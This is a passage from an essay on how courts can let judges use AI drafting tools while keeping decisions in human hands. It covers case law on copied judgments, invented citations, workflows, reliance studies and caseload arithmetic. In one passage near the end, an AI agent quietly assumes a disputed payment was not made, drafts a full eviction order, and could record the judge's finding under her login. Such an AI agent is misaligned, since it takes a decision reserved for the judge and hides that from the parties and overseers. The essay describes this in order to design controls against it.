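A judge who doubts the tenant, for example, has to deal with the bank statement, which shows that the tenant withdrew £600 on the morning she says she paid. The judge could write that the tenant may have spent the money elsewhere, but would then have to explain why the tenant texted Mr Cole nearly three weeks later to ask for the receipt. The judge could start to write that the tenant was perhaps laying a false trail, and may realise halfway through the sentence that she doesn't believe it. A language model would have finished the sentence for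 her. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a realist, it gave new reasons for the same result, so a model's ability to complete the paragraph doesn't show that the conclusion is sound.

In *Justice Shortchanged?*, Chong (2022) treats responsible judicial writing as an ethical obligation, because the parties expect the judge to have thought critically about the dispute from a neutral position. In *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026) raise a similar worry about lawyers, whom law schools promise to teach to "think". In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) predicts that if optimistic forecasts for the technology prove right, opinions will become cheaper to produce and often less deliberative. He also expects them to become more diverse, whereas a columnist on the Canadian legal site Slaw worries that AI drafting will make the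 way judges describe and develop the common law more uniform. Which prediction is right probably depends on whether judges accept a tool's default style.

The evidence for this argument is weak. Judges remember decisions they found they couldn't justify in writing, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Judges also announce many rulings at the end of a hearing and write the reasons later, and a judge who is attached to a result can write reasons that avoid a difficulty as well as any model can. The argument is most convincing when the outcome depends on weighing conflicting evidence, and has little force for an undefended debt claim.

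### Drafting from the judge's own grounds

On a more permissive view, software may draft the ruling once the judge has decided the result and the grounds for it. Only the wording remains at that point, and every month the judge spends on it harms the parties who are waiting. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026) makes this case for AI drafting and argues that the real problem is overworked courts.

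Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, tried to estimate how much time AI could save in drafting a decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), he recorded how long he took to write 130 pages of findings and conclusions in the usual way. After releasing them, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public documents in the same case. He thinks he could have given the parties an answer in two months instead of ten by checking and using an AI draft.

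That is one judge's estimate from one case. He also already knew the answer when he saw the draft, which must have made its mistakes much easier to spot. A judge who used the tool first would have to check 130 pages about a file she had not yet worked through. Still, eight months is a long time for a litigant to wait, and anyone who thinks judges must write everything themselves has to weigh that delay.

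The harder problem is how much the judge must decide before the tool starts drafting. "The tenant loses, no receipt" gives a result and a ground but doesn't address the bank statement. The tool has to leave the statement out or invent an answer to it, and either choice affects whether the tenant has grounds for an appeal. A usable outline would record the judge's finding, the evidence she relied on, and her answer to the losing side's best point. If she can't supply that answer, she discovers the gap in her reasoning before fluent text can hide it. A page of notes therefore preserves most of what defenders of judicial writing want to protect, with much less work.

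Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein would still object, because *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. But the paper mainly criticizes asking a model what a contract or statute means. A judge who does that has not settled the grounds for her decision. The objection applies less to a judge who has interpreted the clause herself and wants the model to set out her interpretation clearly.

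### Law clerks and borrowed words

The most permissive view is that authorship doesn't matter, provided the judge understands the text and adopts it as her own. Its defenders usually start with the example of law clerks. American federal judges hire clerks, mostly recent law graduates, for a year or two. Clerks research the law, write memos before hearings and, in many chambers, write the first draft of the opinion. Some judges give them a detailed outline and rewrite the draft, while others change little. In England, senior judges' judicial assistants research and summarise but generally don't draft judgments.

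Judges sign opinions drafted by young law clerks, which raises the question of whether they may also sign a model's drafts. The law professor Daniel Solove compared Claude, Anthropic's model, to a clerk when a friend criticised AI-written scholarship, suggesting that it is "just a law clerk". The friend's reply in Reason, *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, distinguishes scholarship from judging. It describes an opinion as an exercise of government power that a single judge signs only by convention. On that reasoning, readers of an opinion need to know only that the court stands behind it, whereas readers of a scholarly article care who thought of it.

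Appeal courts provide even better evidence than clerks do that a judge needn't write the reasons for her decision. When one of the three judges hearing an appeal writes the opinion and the other two join it, nobody doubts that all three decided the case. But the two who join have normally read the parties' arguments, attended the hearing and formed a view of the result before they see the draft. The practice is therefore poor evidence that a judge can skip forming her own reasons.

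A clerk who has read the file can also tell the judge halfway through a draft that the reasoning doesn't work, whereas a model asked for a judgment will usually just finish it. Comparing an AI tool to a clerk assumes that the judge uses the tool directly, but in the best-known American failures a clerk or an intern used it, and the judge trusted the draft because he or she thought a person had written it.

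### Judgments copied from the winning side

Courts had to decide what adoption means long before language models, because some judges copied their reasons from the winning side's lawyers.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985) concerned a schoolteacher who applied to run a city's recreation programme. The hiring committee chose a man instead. After a trial, the judge wrote a short memorandum explaining why he had found that she lost the job because of her sex, and asked her lawyer to expand it into full findings. The city objected to the lawyer's draft at length, and the judge then issued his own findings. An appeal court reversed his decision, partly because it thought the way he had prepared the opinion called for close scrutiny.

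The Supreme Court restored the judge's ruling. It disapproved of judges copying a lawyer's draft and warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it held that findings are the court's own even if the judge adopts them word for word. An appeal court may therefore overturn them only if they are "clearly erroneous", meaning that it is firmly convinced of a mistake. The Supreme Court was also reassured that the judge had set the framework himself, the city had been able to respond, and the final findings differed considerably from the lawyer's draft.

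Some American appeal courts remained stricter. The Ninth Circuit (1996), the federal appeal court for the western states, noted that three other circuits consider a judge's lack of personal attention, and described its own approach to wholesale copying as even more critical.

*Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), a Supreme Court of Canada case, concerned a boy who had suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable and awarded about $4 million. Of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment, 321 reproduced the family's written submissions without acknowledgement. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It presumes that judges act with integrity unless a challenger shows that the copying would convince a reasonable, well-informed observer that the judge never thought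 the case through independently and impartially. This judge had rejected some of the family's submissions, changed the damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions in his own words.

The Supreme Court then examined the findings themselves and dismissed the claims against everyone except one doctor, so the family kept only part of its victory. The copying may not have caused the errors in the findings, since the case was medically difficult. But the result shows that a judgment can pass a review of how it was produced and still contain serious mistakes.

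Six months earlier, Alberta's appeal court had sent back judgments that a judge had assembled from both sides' written arguments. The court wanted the parties to receive "a proper adjudication" (Watson Hamilton, 2012). That judge had apparently treated the two sides more equally than the judge in *Cojocaru* did, but the judgments lacked the judge's own explanation of why one argument prevailed over the other.

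The judgment in the English case, *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), came closest to failing. A father and son disputed trading losses of more than €2 million, and the company's barrister attacked their credibility. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) describes how the judge took the barrister's closing speech as a Word file and edited it into a judgment, 94% of which came from the speech. The Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice". Judges may use one side's text extensively, but they must make clear that they have considered the other side's arguments and applied their own judgment to them. New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) adds that they must properly acknowledge the text they use. The court still dismissed the appeal, because it found just enough of the judge's own material to show that he had engaged with the defence.

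### An AI draft under the same tests

Under *Anderson*, the findings in an AI draft would almost certainly belong to the judge who signed it. The ruling requires appeal courts to defer most to findings about which witness to believe, because only the trial judge sees the witnesses' manner and hears their tone. If two witnesses tell coherent, plausible stories and no outside evidence contradicts the one the judge believes, her choice "can virtually never be clear error". If software wrote "The court preferred Mr Cole's evidence" and the judge signed the draft, an appeal court would defer to an impression of Mr Cole that she may never have formed. That is a strong practical reason for her to write the credibility findings herself.

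The good signs in *Anderson* also suggest that a judge can use AI properly by writing the memorandum before the AI drafts the reasons, then revising the draft substantially. The city's chance to respond is harder to reproduce, because parties don't normally see a judge's working draft, whoever wrote it.

The test in *Cojocaru* probably allows more use of AI than some lawyers hope. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, seems too confident in arguing that a judgment written with AI assistance would likely fail it. The judge in *Cojocaru* copied 87% of the paragraphs from one side's lawyers without rebutting the presumption of integrity, and a tool that neither party controls looks less partial than an opponent's lawyer. A challenger would need evidence that the judge hadn't thought about the case, and an AI draft seldom contains any. An invented citation is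 an exception, because a reasonable person would at least conclude that the judge hadn't read the cited case. Lee allows that a judgment might survive if the legal point was right, but she doubts it.

*Crinion* demands the most of written reasons, because the judgment itself has to show the judge's independent thought. But a model can easily write two respectful paragraphs about the losing side's arguments, so their presence is weak evidence that the judge considered those arguments. Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, observed that information technology had made it "seductively easy" to copy and "embarrassingly easy" to prove the copying. Copying from an AI draft is just as easy, but the losing side can't prove it because they have no original to compare with the judgment.

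The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* reports that the Crinions' lawyers called a judge's independent thought "of its nature unknowable" and argued that a judgment should therefore be assessed by the impression it gives. That was reasonable when making a judgment look careful took effort. Now that AI can draft one easily, the judge's own notes, dated before the draft, would be better evidence of the judge's thinking than the finished text.

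The two problems can also combine. Folsom, discussing *State v. Payne*, a criminal case with bogus citations, notes that judges sometimes have prosecutors write for them. If the prosecutor uses AI, a judge can sign a model's draft even though no one in her chambers used AI.

### Invented cases in signed orders

Julien Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in June 2025 and withdrew it after a lawyer pointed out that it contained made-up quotations and authorities. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and without disclosing it, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Neals then banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting.

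Judge Wingate replaced his order in the Mississippi diversity case after a clerk's use of Perplexity came to light. The first order also contained allegations that weren't in the original complaint. He told the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, that a second law clerk would review every draft before it reached him and that staff would attach printed copies of the cited cases.

Wingate's change, printing the cases, looks more useful than a prohibition. Neals said the intern's law school already prohibited AI in internships, so a prohibition had failed once. Printing the cases exposes an invented one whether it came from a model, a clerk or a party's lawyer. It wouldn't show that the draft left out a real case or gave a reason the judge never held.

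Other judges responded by regulating AI use in their chambers. Rodriguez requires his staff to clear each new tool with him and check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, openly uses AI for first drafts of some orders and wrote guidelines for her chambers. She told Bloomberg Government that judges may not realise how many incoming student assistants learned to write with generative AI and assume they can use it at work.

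It is less clear whether a Quebec judge used AI. In March 2026 La Presse reported that the judge's decision cited cases that don't exist. Lee states as fact that the judge used AI, but *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), a Canadian Press report in CFJC Today, describes this only as a possibility. The judge could, for example, have taken the references from a lawyer's submissions. La Presse's report added to the urgency behind Quebec's guidelines, under which judges should not let AI write their reasons and can't blame a tool for an error.

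Schlegel argues in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that a judge's mistake does more damage than a lawyer's because a ruling becomes law and can affect later cases. That applies most clearly to appeal courts. Neals and Wingate are trial judges, whose rulings don't bind other courts, though lawyers still cite them. A trial judge's error most affects the parties, who have to obey the order while the error is being corrected.

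The tax tribunal judge who used Copilot in *VP Evans* (2025) took a narrower and more open approach. The judge was deciding a procedural application on the papers and did not have to assess whether a witness was telling the truth. The judge treated Copilot's summaries of the documents as first drafts, checked them, and did no legal research with AI. The judge disclosed all this in the decision, so the parties could look for mistakes in the summaries and raise them on appeal, which is difficult for anyone who doesn't know that AI was used.

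### New York's bill

New York may punish judges for some of these errors. Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced bill S.10741 on 16 November 2026 and plans to push for it in the 2027 session. Under the bill, a judge would commit misconduct by knowingly or recklessly including, relying on or adopting fabricated legal authority in a ruling. The bill expressly provides that using AI is not in itself misconduct, so the headline of Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) is misleading.

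Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026) explains that the bill covers only material fabrications, which are those that could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. These include seriously false descriptions of real sources as well as invented sources. The bill excludes good-faith interpretations of the law and minor errors that a court can fix quickly without harm. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate, considering how many fabrications there were, whether they affected the result, what checks or training the judge had, and whether the judge corrected them promptly. It could impose sanctions or refer the judge to the Assembly to consider impeachment.

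Recklessness is a good test for drafts that staff prepare. A judge who signs an intern's work without checking any citations can't easily claim to have taken care, but has a decent defence if a clerk evaded a serious system of checks. The test also gives judges a reason to set up such a system before anything goes wrong.

But the bill is about legal authority. The phrases that Wingate's order wrongly attributed to the Mississippi law would probably count as a false description of a real source. The 11 plaintiffs it named who weren't parties probably wouldn't count, since a list of parties isn't legal authority. The bill also wouldn't apply to the judge in the builder's case, whose draft contained nothing invented. A disciplinary finding wouldn't automatically reverse the ruling, so a party who lost because of an invented case would still have to appeal.

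### Reversing the conclusion

None of these rules helps a judge decide which parts of a draft she needs to think through herself. One way to find out is to imagine that the other side had won and ask which paragraphs would have to change. Those paragraphs either contain part of the decision or follow from a part that does, while the rest probably describe the dispute.

Suppose software has drafted this judgment against the tenant:

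| Paragraph in the draft | If the tenant had won |
|---|---|
| 1. The court must evict a tenant who owes two months' rent, here £1,800, on the day of the hearing. | No change |
| 2. Rent of £6,300 has fallen due, and both sides agree that the tenant has paid £4,050. | No change |
| 3. The tenant says she also gave Mr Cole £600 in cash on 14 March. He denies it. | No change |
| 4. A tenant without a receipt cannot prove a cash payment. | Must change |
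| 5. The tenant has given two dates for the payment, and her account is unreliable. | The first half stays, the second must change |
| 6. Mr Cole gave his evidence clearly, and the court accepts it. | The court could still call him clear, but not accept his denial |
| 7. The tenant therefore owes £2,250. | Becomes £1,650 |
| 8. She must leave within 21 days. | Disappears |

The test shows that paragraph 4 is a ruling against the tenant, although it looks like background law and a busy judge might pass over it. The ruling is questionable if a later appeal case allows judges to accept a tenant's word alone. Paragraphs 5 and 6 are findings about who is telling the truth. The judge should write all three paragraphs herself, or at least give the tool her reasons for them. Paragraph 7 also has to change, but only because the finding about the £600 has changed, so the tool can write it once the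 judge has made that finding.

The test also helps find what a draft leaves out. To rule for the tenant, the judge would have to add something about the bank withdrawal and the text message, which the draft doesn't mention. The judge ought to answer, at least briefly, anything that the opposite judgment would need. A judge who can't answer the text message may decide that the tenant should win.

It is also a better way to assess copied judgments than the percentages in *Cojocaru* and *Crinion*. A judge could copy nine-tenths of a judgment harmlessly if those parts set out agreed facts and settled law. In *Cojocaru*, the Supreme Court of Canada also looked beyond the share of copied text. It read the reasons as a whole and asked whether the judge had reached a conclusion on each of the main issues. In *Crinion*, the borrowed text came from a speech meant to destroy the defendants' credibility,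 and that kind of passage would have had to change if they had won.

Some decisions, such as the moving date in paragraph 8, have no opposite. There, the judge could ask what she would have to write to justify 42 days rather than 21. If the draft gives no reason for either figure, the software has chosen the date and nobody has explained it. A judgment with two independent grounds needs a separate test for each, because reversing one would leave the result unchanged and make that ground look unimportant. In a 130-page judgment, it would make sense to test only the disputed issues.

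A judge could quickly have the software draft the opposite judgment and compare the two. Some differences would be accidental, since models rarely write the same paragraph twice. The comparison would still be useful if the second draft were as persuasive as the first, because the judge would then know not to rely on the quality of the writing in deciding who should win. But if both drafts came from the summary in the builder's case, neither would mention the email about the price, and the judge would have to work from the file to find what was missing.

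## Arranging the work so that people judge first

A judge has to go back to the file to find what a draft leaves out. If she reads the file before the summary, she can notice that the summary omits, for example, an email about the price, whereas if she starts with the summary, she may open the file only to confirm what she already believes. Setting the reading order is the most practical design choice available to a court because it doesn't require buying a better model. The main drawback is that reading the file first takes more time.

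### Schlegel's ten phases

The fullest published sequence comes from Scott Schlegel, a judge on Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, who set it out in *AI in Chambers* (2025). He wrote it for appeals, though he thinks trial judges can adapt it for routine motions. Suppose the tenant appeals against her eviction, arguing that the trial judge wrongly treated a receipt as essential. An appeal judge using the method would go through these phases:

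1. *Human review.* She reads the briefs and the record, identifies the errors the tenant alleges, does some preliminary research and settles on an "analytical direction". She uses no generative AI.
2. *Neutral memo.* The tool summarises both sides' arguments, builds a timeline and lists the disputed facts. Her prompts tell it not to take a position.
3. *Alignment test.* She questions the tool to see whether it has grasped the case. She asks for the strongest argument for the trial court's ruling, then the best counterargument, and then which facts each side stresses and the other ignores.
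4. *Error log.* She notes what the tool got wrong, including any facts that aren't in the record.
5. *First draft.* Once she has set a position, she gives the tool the result and her reasons, and it writes a draft.
6. *Style.* The tool adjusts the draft to match her earlier rulings.
7. *AI review.* The tool looks for doubtful citations, overstatement and missed procedural requirements.
8. *Human check.* Her chambers run the citations through a legal database, and a person compares every factual statement with the record.
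9. *Monthly review.* Chambers compare AI-assisted rulings with others and see whether drafting got faster.
10. *Prompt library.* Chambers keep the prompts that worked.

According to Butler (2025) in *Augmenting justice*, Schlegel considers the first phase the most important and describes it as doing your job. The eighth phase, the human check, catches embarrassing errors. It should have exposed the fake case law in a Georgia divorce order that an appeal court overturned, a case mentioned in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. But the AI review comes just before the human check, and an AI report that finds no errors could make the person checking less careful. It would be safer for that person to finish checking before opening the report.

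Schlegel says waiting may be the right choice for many judges, and he warns that ordinary commercial tools may struggle with the large records that follow a full trial. The method could still spread widely, because he helps lead a judicial AI consortium that had 325 members at the last count, according to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*.

Other judges do more of the writing themselves. Thomson Reuters' *From bot to bench* describes a seven-step workflow from an American Bar Association webinar, in which the judge takes the first look at the case and drafts all the findings and legal conclusions. A judge writing in Law360's *Judges On AI* doesn't let AI draft opinions, evaluate evidence or recommend outcomes. Both approaches exclude Schlegel's fifth phase, although a judge who has already written down her grounds gives up much less by using it.

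### The gap between phases one and five

The weak point is earlier, where an "analytical direction" could mean either "the tenant should probably win" or just "this appeal is about how people prove cash payments". Schlegel's checklist has a box for the draft that follows the judge's position, but none for writing down a view before the tool produces anything.

The appeal judge may therefore reach the third phase undecided. She asks the tool for the strongest argument for the ruling, and it replies that the trial judge simply disbelieved the tenant and appeal courts defer to findings on credibility. This argument is good but fails if the trial judge disbelieved the tenant only because of a mistaken rule about receipts. By the time the appeal judge settles her position in phase five, she may not remember that the argument came from the tool.

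Schlegel could fairly reply that judges are supposed to hear arguments before they decide. Briefs are one-sided too, and his prompts ask for both sides. But the landlord and the tenant can answer each other's briefs, while neither sees what the tool wrote.

How much this matters probably depends on how well the judge did the first phase. In an experiment outside law, reported in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products using Amazon customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary moved opinions by an estimated 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and by 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. A judge who has read the record carefully is therefore in a safer position when phase three begins than one who skimmed it, who is closer to the participants who saw the summary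 first.

She may also misjudge how much the AI influences her. The AI summary influenced people more than the reviews did in about 28% of their ratings, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%.

This problem is easy to fix. At the end of the first phase, the judge writes down her provisional result and main reason, which the Quebec self-assessment also calls for, and she rereads the note after phase three. If she has changed her mind, she can see which argument changed it. If neither party made that argument, she can put it to them before relying on it.

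In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes software that asks a judge to frame the issue before it offers anything, then shows the judge's framing next to the parties'. A judge whose framing follows one brief almost word for word can then ask whether she has anchored on it. The software would also store the judge's first inclination and show it to her later. Dominguez Braswell admits that this might harden a first instinct instead of testing it, and wants someone to validate the design before courts trust it.

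### Experiments on deciding first

None of the experiments below used judges deciding real cases, and most had nothing to do with law.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three-quarters of the time. In some versions the advice appeared immediately. In others, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the advice. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time in the other versions.

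The obstacles helped, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. On the same questions, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without any advice, 8% with immediate advice, and 27% with the obstacles. Accuracy over all questions hardly differed between the immediate and delayed versions. Deciding first and merely waiting did not differ significantly either, so perhaps any pause would do. Participants found the versions with obstacles more complex. The less they liked or trusted a version, the better they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a court that chooses software by its users' preferences may well choose the wrong version.

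Professionals showed a smaller effect. In *Who Goes First* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results. Those eight agreed with the AI on 89% of findings in the end, against 91% for the others. The two groups took about the same time and had nearly identical overall accuracy, at 90% and 91%. The radiologists who made a diagnosis first also thought the AI less useful.

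More worryingly, the radiologists seldom changed their minds. After seeing the AI's results, the eight who had judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so some of this was stubbornness.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same thing on a larger scale in ten existing datasets, one of them on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their first judgment only 34% of the time, but when the advice was wrong and their first judgment was correct, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues propose collecting the human and AI judgments separately and asking a second person to decide when they differ. In their calculations, this beat ordinary advice by about 4.5 percentage points.

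Tie-breaking suits a court badly. The second person would outvote the judge to whom the court has reserved the decision, and in the eviction case that person wouldn't have heard the tenant or Mr Cole. It would also add work, since ties arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A court could instead treat a disagreement as a reason for the same judge to look again, which would take less work.

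In some work, seeing the AI's answer first may be better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before consulting a customised version of GPT-4, and 85% when GPT-4 went first. The three-point gap between the last two scores could easily be chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

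The software may be part of the explanation. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the tool along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the tool's list contained all three of the doctor's own diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it wasn't given them. Instructing the tool to disregard the doctor's view didn't reliably work. Some of these doctors thought they were getting a second opinion when the tool was repeating their own. The Shenzhen judges openly asked for such agreement when they had a model justify an outcome already decided. A court that makes judges record a view first should therefore hide that view from the tool.

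In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight specialists marked brief disruptions in recordings of sleep. Their counts were more accurate when they used AI to check their manual scoring than when they used it from the start, but this took longer, and most of them preferred having AI from the start. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 adults practised judging health claims, some seeing the AI's answer first and some the evidence first. When 474 of them returned about eight days later to judge new claims unaided, those who had seen the evidence first did no better than the others. Judging first may therefore protect the decision at hand without improving people's later judgment.

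People seem to find suggested numbers especially hard to resist. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' final estimates were on average about halfway between their own unaided estimates and the AI's. If the same held for the moving date, a judge who wrote down 42 days and then saw a suggestion of 14 would give the tenant about 28 days. For figures, hiding the AI's suggestion altogether looks safer than showing it after the judge has written one down.

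All this evidence applies imperfectly to legal work. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies of reliance typically use systems that predict a single label, which a person accepts or rejects. A judge reading a four-page memo accepts some of it, rejects some and absorbs the rest without noticing.

Whether the results favour judging first depends on why the court reserved the decision. If the reason was competence and the tool is more accurate, a procedure that makes people ignore good advice does harm. If the reason was authority, the court wants the judge's own view and can accept slightly less agreement with the software. Nobody has shown that any tool assesses the tenant's credibility more accurately than a judge, so the court loses little by having the judge assess it first.

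### Controls in the software

Good habits tend to fail on busy days. Dominguez Braswell already uses standing instructions and careful prompts to make her AI tools pause, and finds that they work inconsistently and depend on the judge remembering them. Software can enforce the order instead. For the original eviction hearing, it could release material like this:

| Material | When the judge can open it |
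|---|---|
| The file, and every payment that either side mentions, with page references | At once |
| The arrears with and without the disputed £600 | At once, with no result marked |
| The best arguments for each side | After she has saved a provisional view |
| Draft reasons | After she has recorded her finding and her grounds |
| An opinion on who is telling the truth | Never |

To keep outcomes out, as the last row requires, the court has to remove the outcome field and also make the tool decline to say who should win. Schlegel's second phase relies on prompts such as "Do not take a position", but a tired judge can follow one of those with "so who should win?" and get an answer. In its pilot, the Superior Court of Québec made its tool decline requests for legal opinions. Some opinion will still show in the tool's choice of words.

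The third row depends on a software lock that keeps the arguments closed until the judge saves a tentative answer and her main reason. She must be able to enter "undecided", or the lock will push her into a view she doesn't hold and may then be slow to give up. She can also get past the lock by typing only a full stop, because software can't make her think about the case first. Dominguez Braswell would protect the saved view in the same way as a judge's notes and draft opinions, so that nobody can mine it to profile how judges decide.

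A more selective design shows the tool's advice only when it is likely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people first estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. The tool then showed its own estimate only if it predicted that this would be more accurate than theirs. That would spare judges a lot of reading, but training such a tool requires past cases with known outcomes. Courts have that information for missed hearings, but they seldom find out who lied, so a tool that advises on honesty would be harder to train.

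Accepting a suggestion should take the same effort as rejecting it, and neither option should be preselected. In the Home Office's immigration tool, rejecting took more effort. In the earlier example, the official spent an hour a day explaining 20 rejections. If she spread that hour over all 100 cases, she would have 36 seconds for each, enough to name the document that decided it.

Access permissions should allow only the judge who heard the tenant, or a named substitute, to record the finding about the £600. Butler reports that Schlegel wants courts to identify the points where human judgment is critical and put the right person at each. An access rule does this better than a policy, provided that staff don't share passwords. A similar rule could stop the court office from issuing an order until the judge has approved that exact text, which might have kept Judge Wingate's unreviewed draft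 off the docket.

Agents make these rules more urgent. According to Lawfare, AI models increasingly search the web, retrieve documents, run code and keep track of intermediate results. Suppose a clerk tells an agent to prepare the tenant's order. The agent reads the ledger, finds the disputed cash payment, assumes for the moment that the tenant didn't make it, and goes on to draft the whole eviction order. The judge then receives a complete document in which the decision reserved for the judge appears only as an assumption in a footnote.

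The agent should stop at the dispute, state the question for the judge and wait for her finding. An instruction to stop isn't enough, because the agent may fail to recognise "I gave Dave the rest in March" as a dispute. Blocking orders in the court's own system while the finding is blank is more reliable. The agent also needs its own account that can't record findings. If it works through the judge's login, it can fill in the blank itself, and the record will show her name.

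### Twelve minutes a file

All these controls depend on the judge having time to form a view. Suppose she has six hours for thirty files of 60 pages each. That gives her 12 minutes per file, enough to read eight pages at a minute and a half a page. Reading all thirty files in full would take 45 hours.

An experienced judge doesn't read every page at the same speed. But even if half the file consists of standard forms that she can skim in ten seconds each, she needs 50 minutes, about four times the 12 minutes she has. The one-page summary fits easily into that time, so she will read only the summary, and the provisional view she saves will be based on it alone. The lock then does some harm, because it leaves a dated note in the record that looks like independent judgment.

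Time pressure probably also strengthens the summary's influence. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied more on the AI when they had less time. The shoppers who read an AI summary first could still change their minds when they saw the reviews, but they had only four to read. A judge who leaves 52 pages unread doesn't get the same chance to correct a first impression.

Reports of productivity seldom include the figures needed to check for this. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, says that an AI assistant called Prometea helped legal professionals in Argentina process nearly 490 cases a month instead of 130. If the same people worked the same hours, the time for each case fell by almost three-quarters. All of that saving may have come from typing, but the article doesn't give staff numbers or reading times, so the increase is equally consistent with people approving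 drafts they had barely looked at. Schlegel's ninth phase similarly tracks whether drafting gets faster but not whether the first phase gets shorter. A chambers that takes on more files because drafting is quick will have to spend less time on other work, and reading is the easiest part to cut because nobody sees it.

### Fewer files, triage or open delegation

The most direct remedy is to give the judge fewer files. At 90 minutes each, she can read four a day, so thirty files would take her seven and a half days. Few courts could give every case that much time, but anything less is hard to defend where someone may go to prison or lose a child.

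A faster version limits how much the judge reads. If each side named the five pages it relied on most, she could read those ten pages in 15 minutes and take five more minutes to form a view. At 20 minutes a file, she would finish 18 a day. The risk is mainly to people without lawyers, who may not know which five pages to choose.

*Triage* means sorting the files so that the judge spends her time where there is something to decide. Suppose three of the thirty involve a disputed payment. Reading those in full takes her four and a half hours, which leaves 90 minutes for the other 27, or 3 minutes 20 seconds each. That could be enough to compare an undisputed ledger with the threshold if the software links each figure to its page. With a fourth disputed file, she would have no time left for the rest. Triage helps only when disputes are fairly rare, so a court should count them before relying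 on it.

Sorting cases is also a decision, though it may not look like one, because a tenant whose case goes in the wrong pile gets only three minutes. The sorting rule should therefore be one that a clerk can check, such as whether anyone has mentioned a payment missing from the ledger. Sorting by a score for how difficult a case looks would hide the decision again.

The remaining option is to let software decide a class of cases openly, as British law already allows for many benefit decisions. A court would normally need legislation to do this, and the legislature would have to define the class, require published error rates and give anyone affected the right to a fresh decision by a judge. If software decided the 27 undisputed cases, the judge would have 90 minutes a day to spare, enough to rehear one of them. If two tenants a day asked for a rehearing, a backlog would build. Having almost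 no requests wouldn't prove the decisions were right, since few defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases even respond to the claim.

Open delegation at least makes clear who decided, and it gives people a reason to check the result. It makes most sense where the facts are agreed, the stakes are small and three minutes of a person's review would add nothing. Evictions don't fit, because a tenant who never replied may still have paid. Triage with a short daily list suits them better, and the court has to set the length of that list by how long the disputed files take to read. If it instead divides the day among thirty files, the judge will be back to reading summaries.

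## Checking whether people still decide

Even if a court reserves the right decisions for its judges and keeps their daily lists short, the judges may be signing whatever the software proposes a year later. To find out, the court has to measure what they do. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but also the easiest to misread.

### The override rate

Suppose two courts use software that proposes outcomes in small money claims, and the judges in both override 4% of its proposals. In the first court, the software is wrong in 4% of cases and the judges catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong in 12% of cases and the judges override only the few proposals they happen to read closely. The second court issues at least 80 wrong orders in every 1,000 cases, even though its override rate is the same as the first court's.

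A high rate of disagreement is also ambiguous, because judges may be carefully correcting a poor tool or stubbornly rejecting a good one. Either way, cases like the builder's count as agreement.

Changes in the override rate are more useful. If the rate falls from 12% to 4% in the month the court doubles its daily lists, and the software hasn't changed, the judges have probably stopped checking. Comparing judges also helps. If colleagues with similar cases override the tool 4% of the time, a judge who has handled 600 cases would normally have overridden it about 24 times. If she never has, a senior judge should find out why.

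### Hiding the tool's answer

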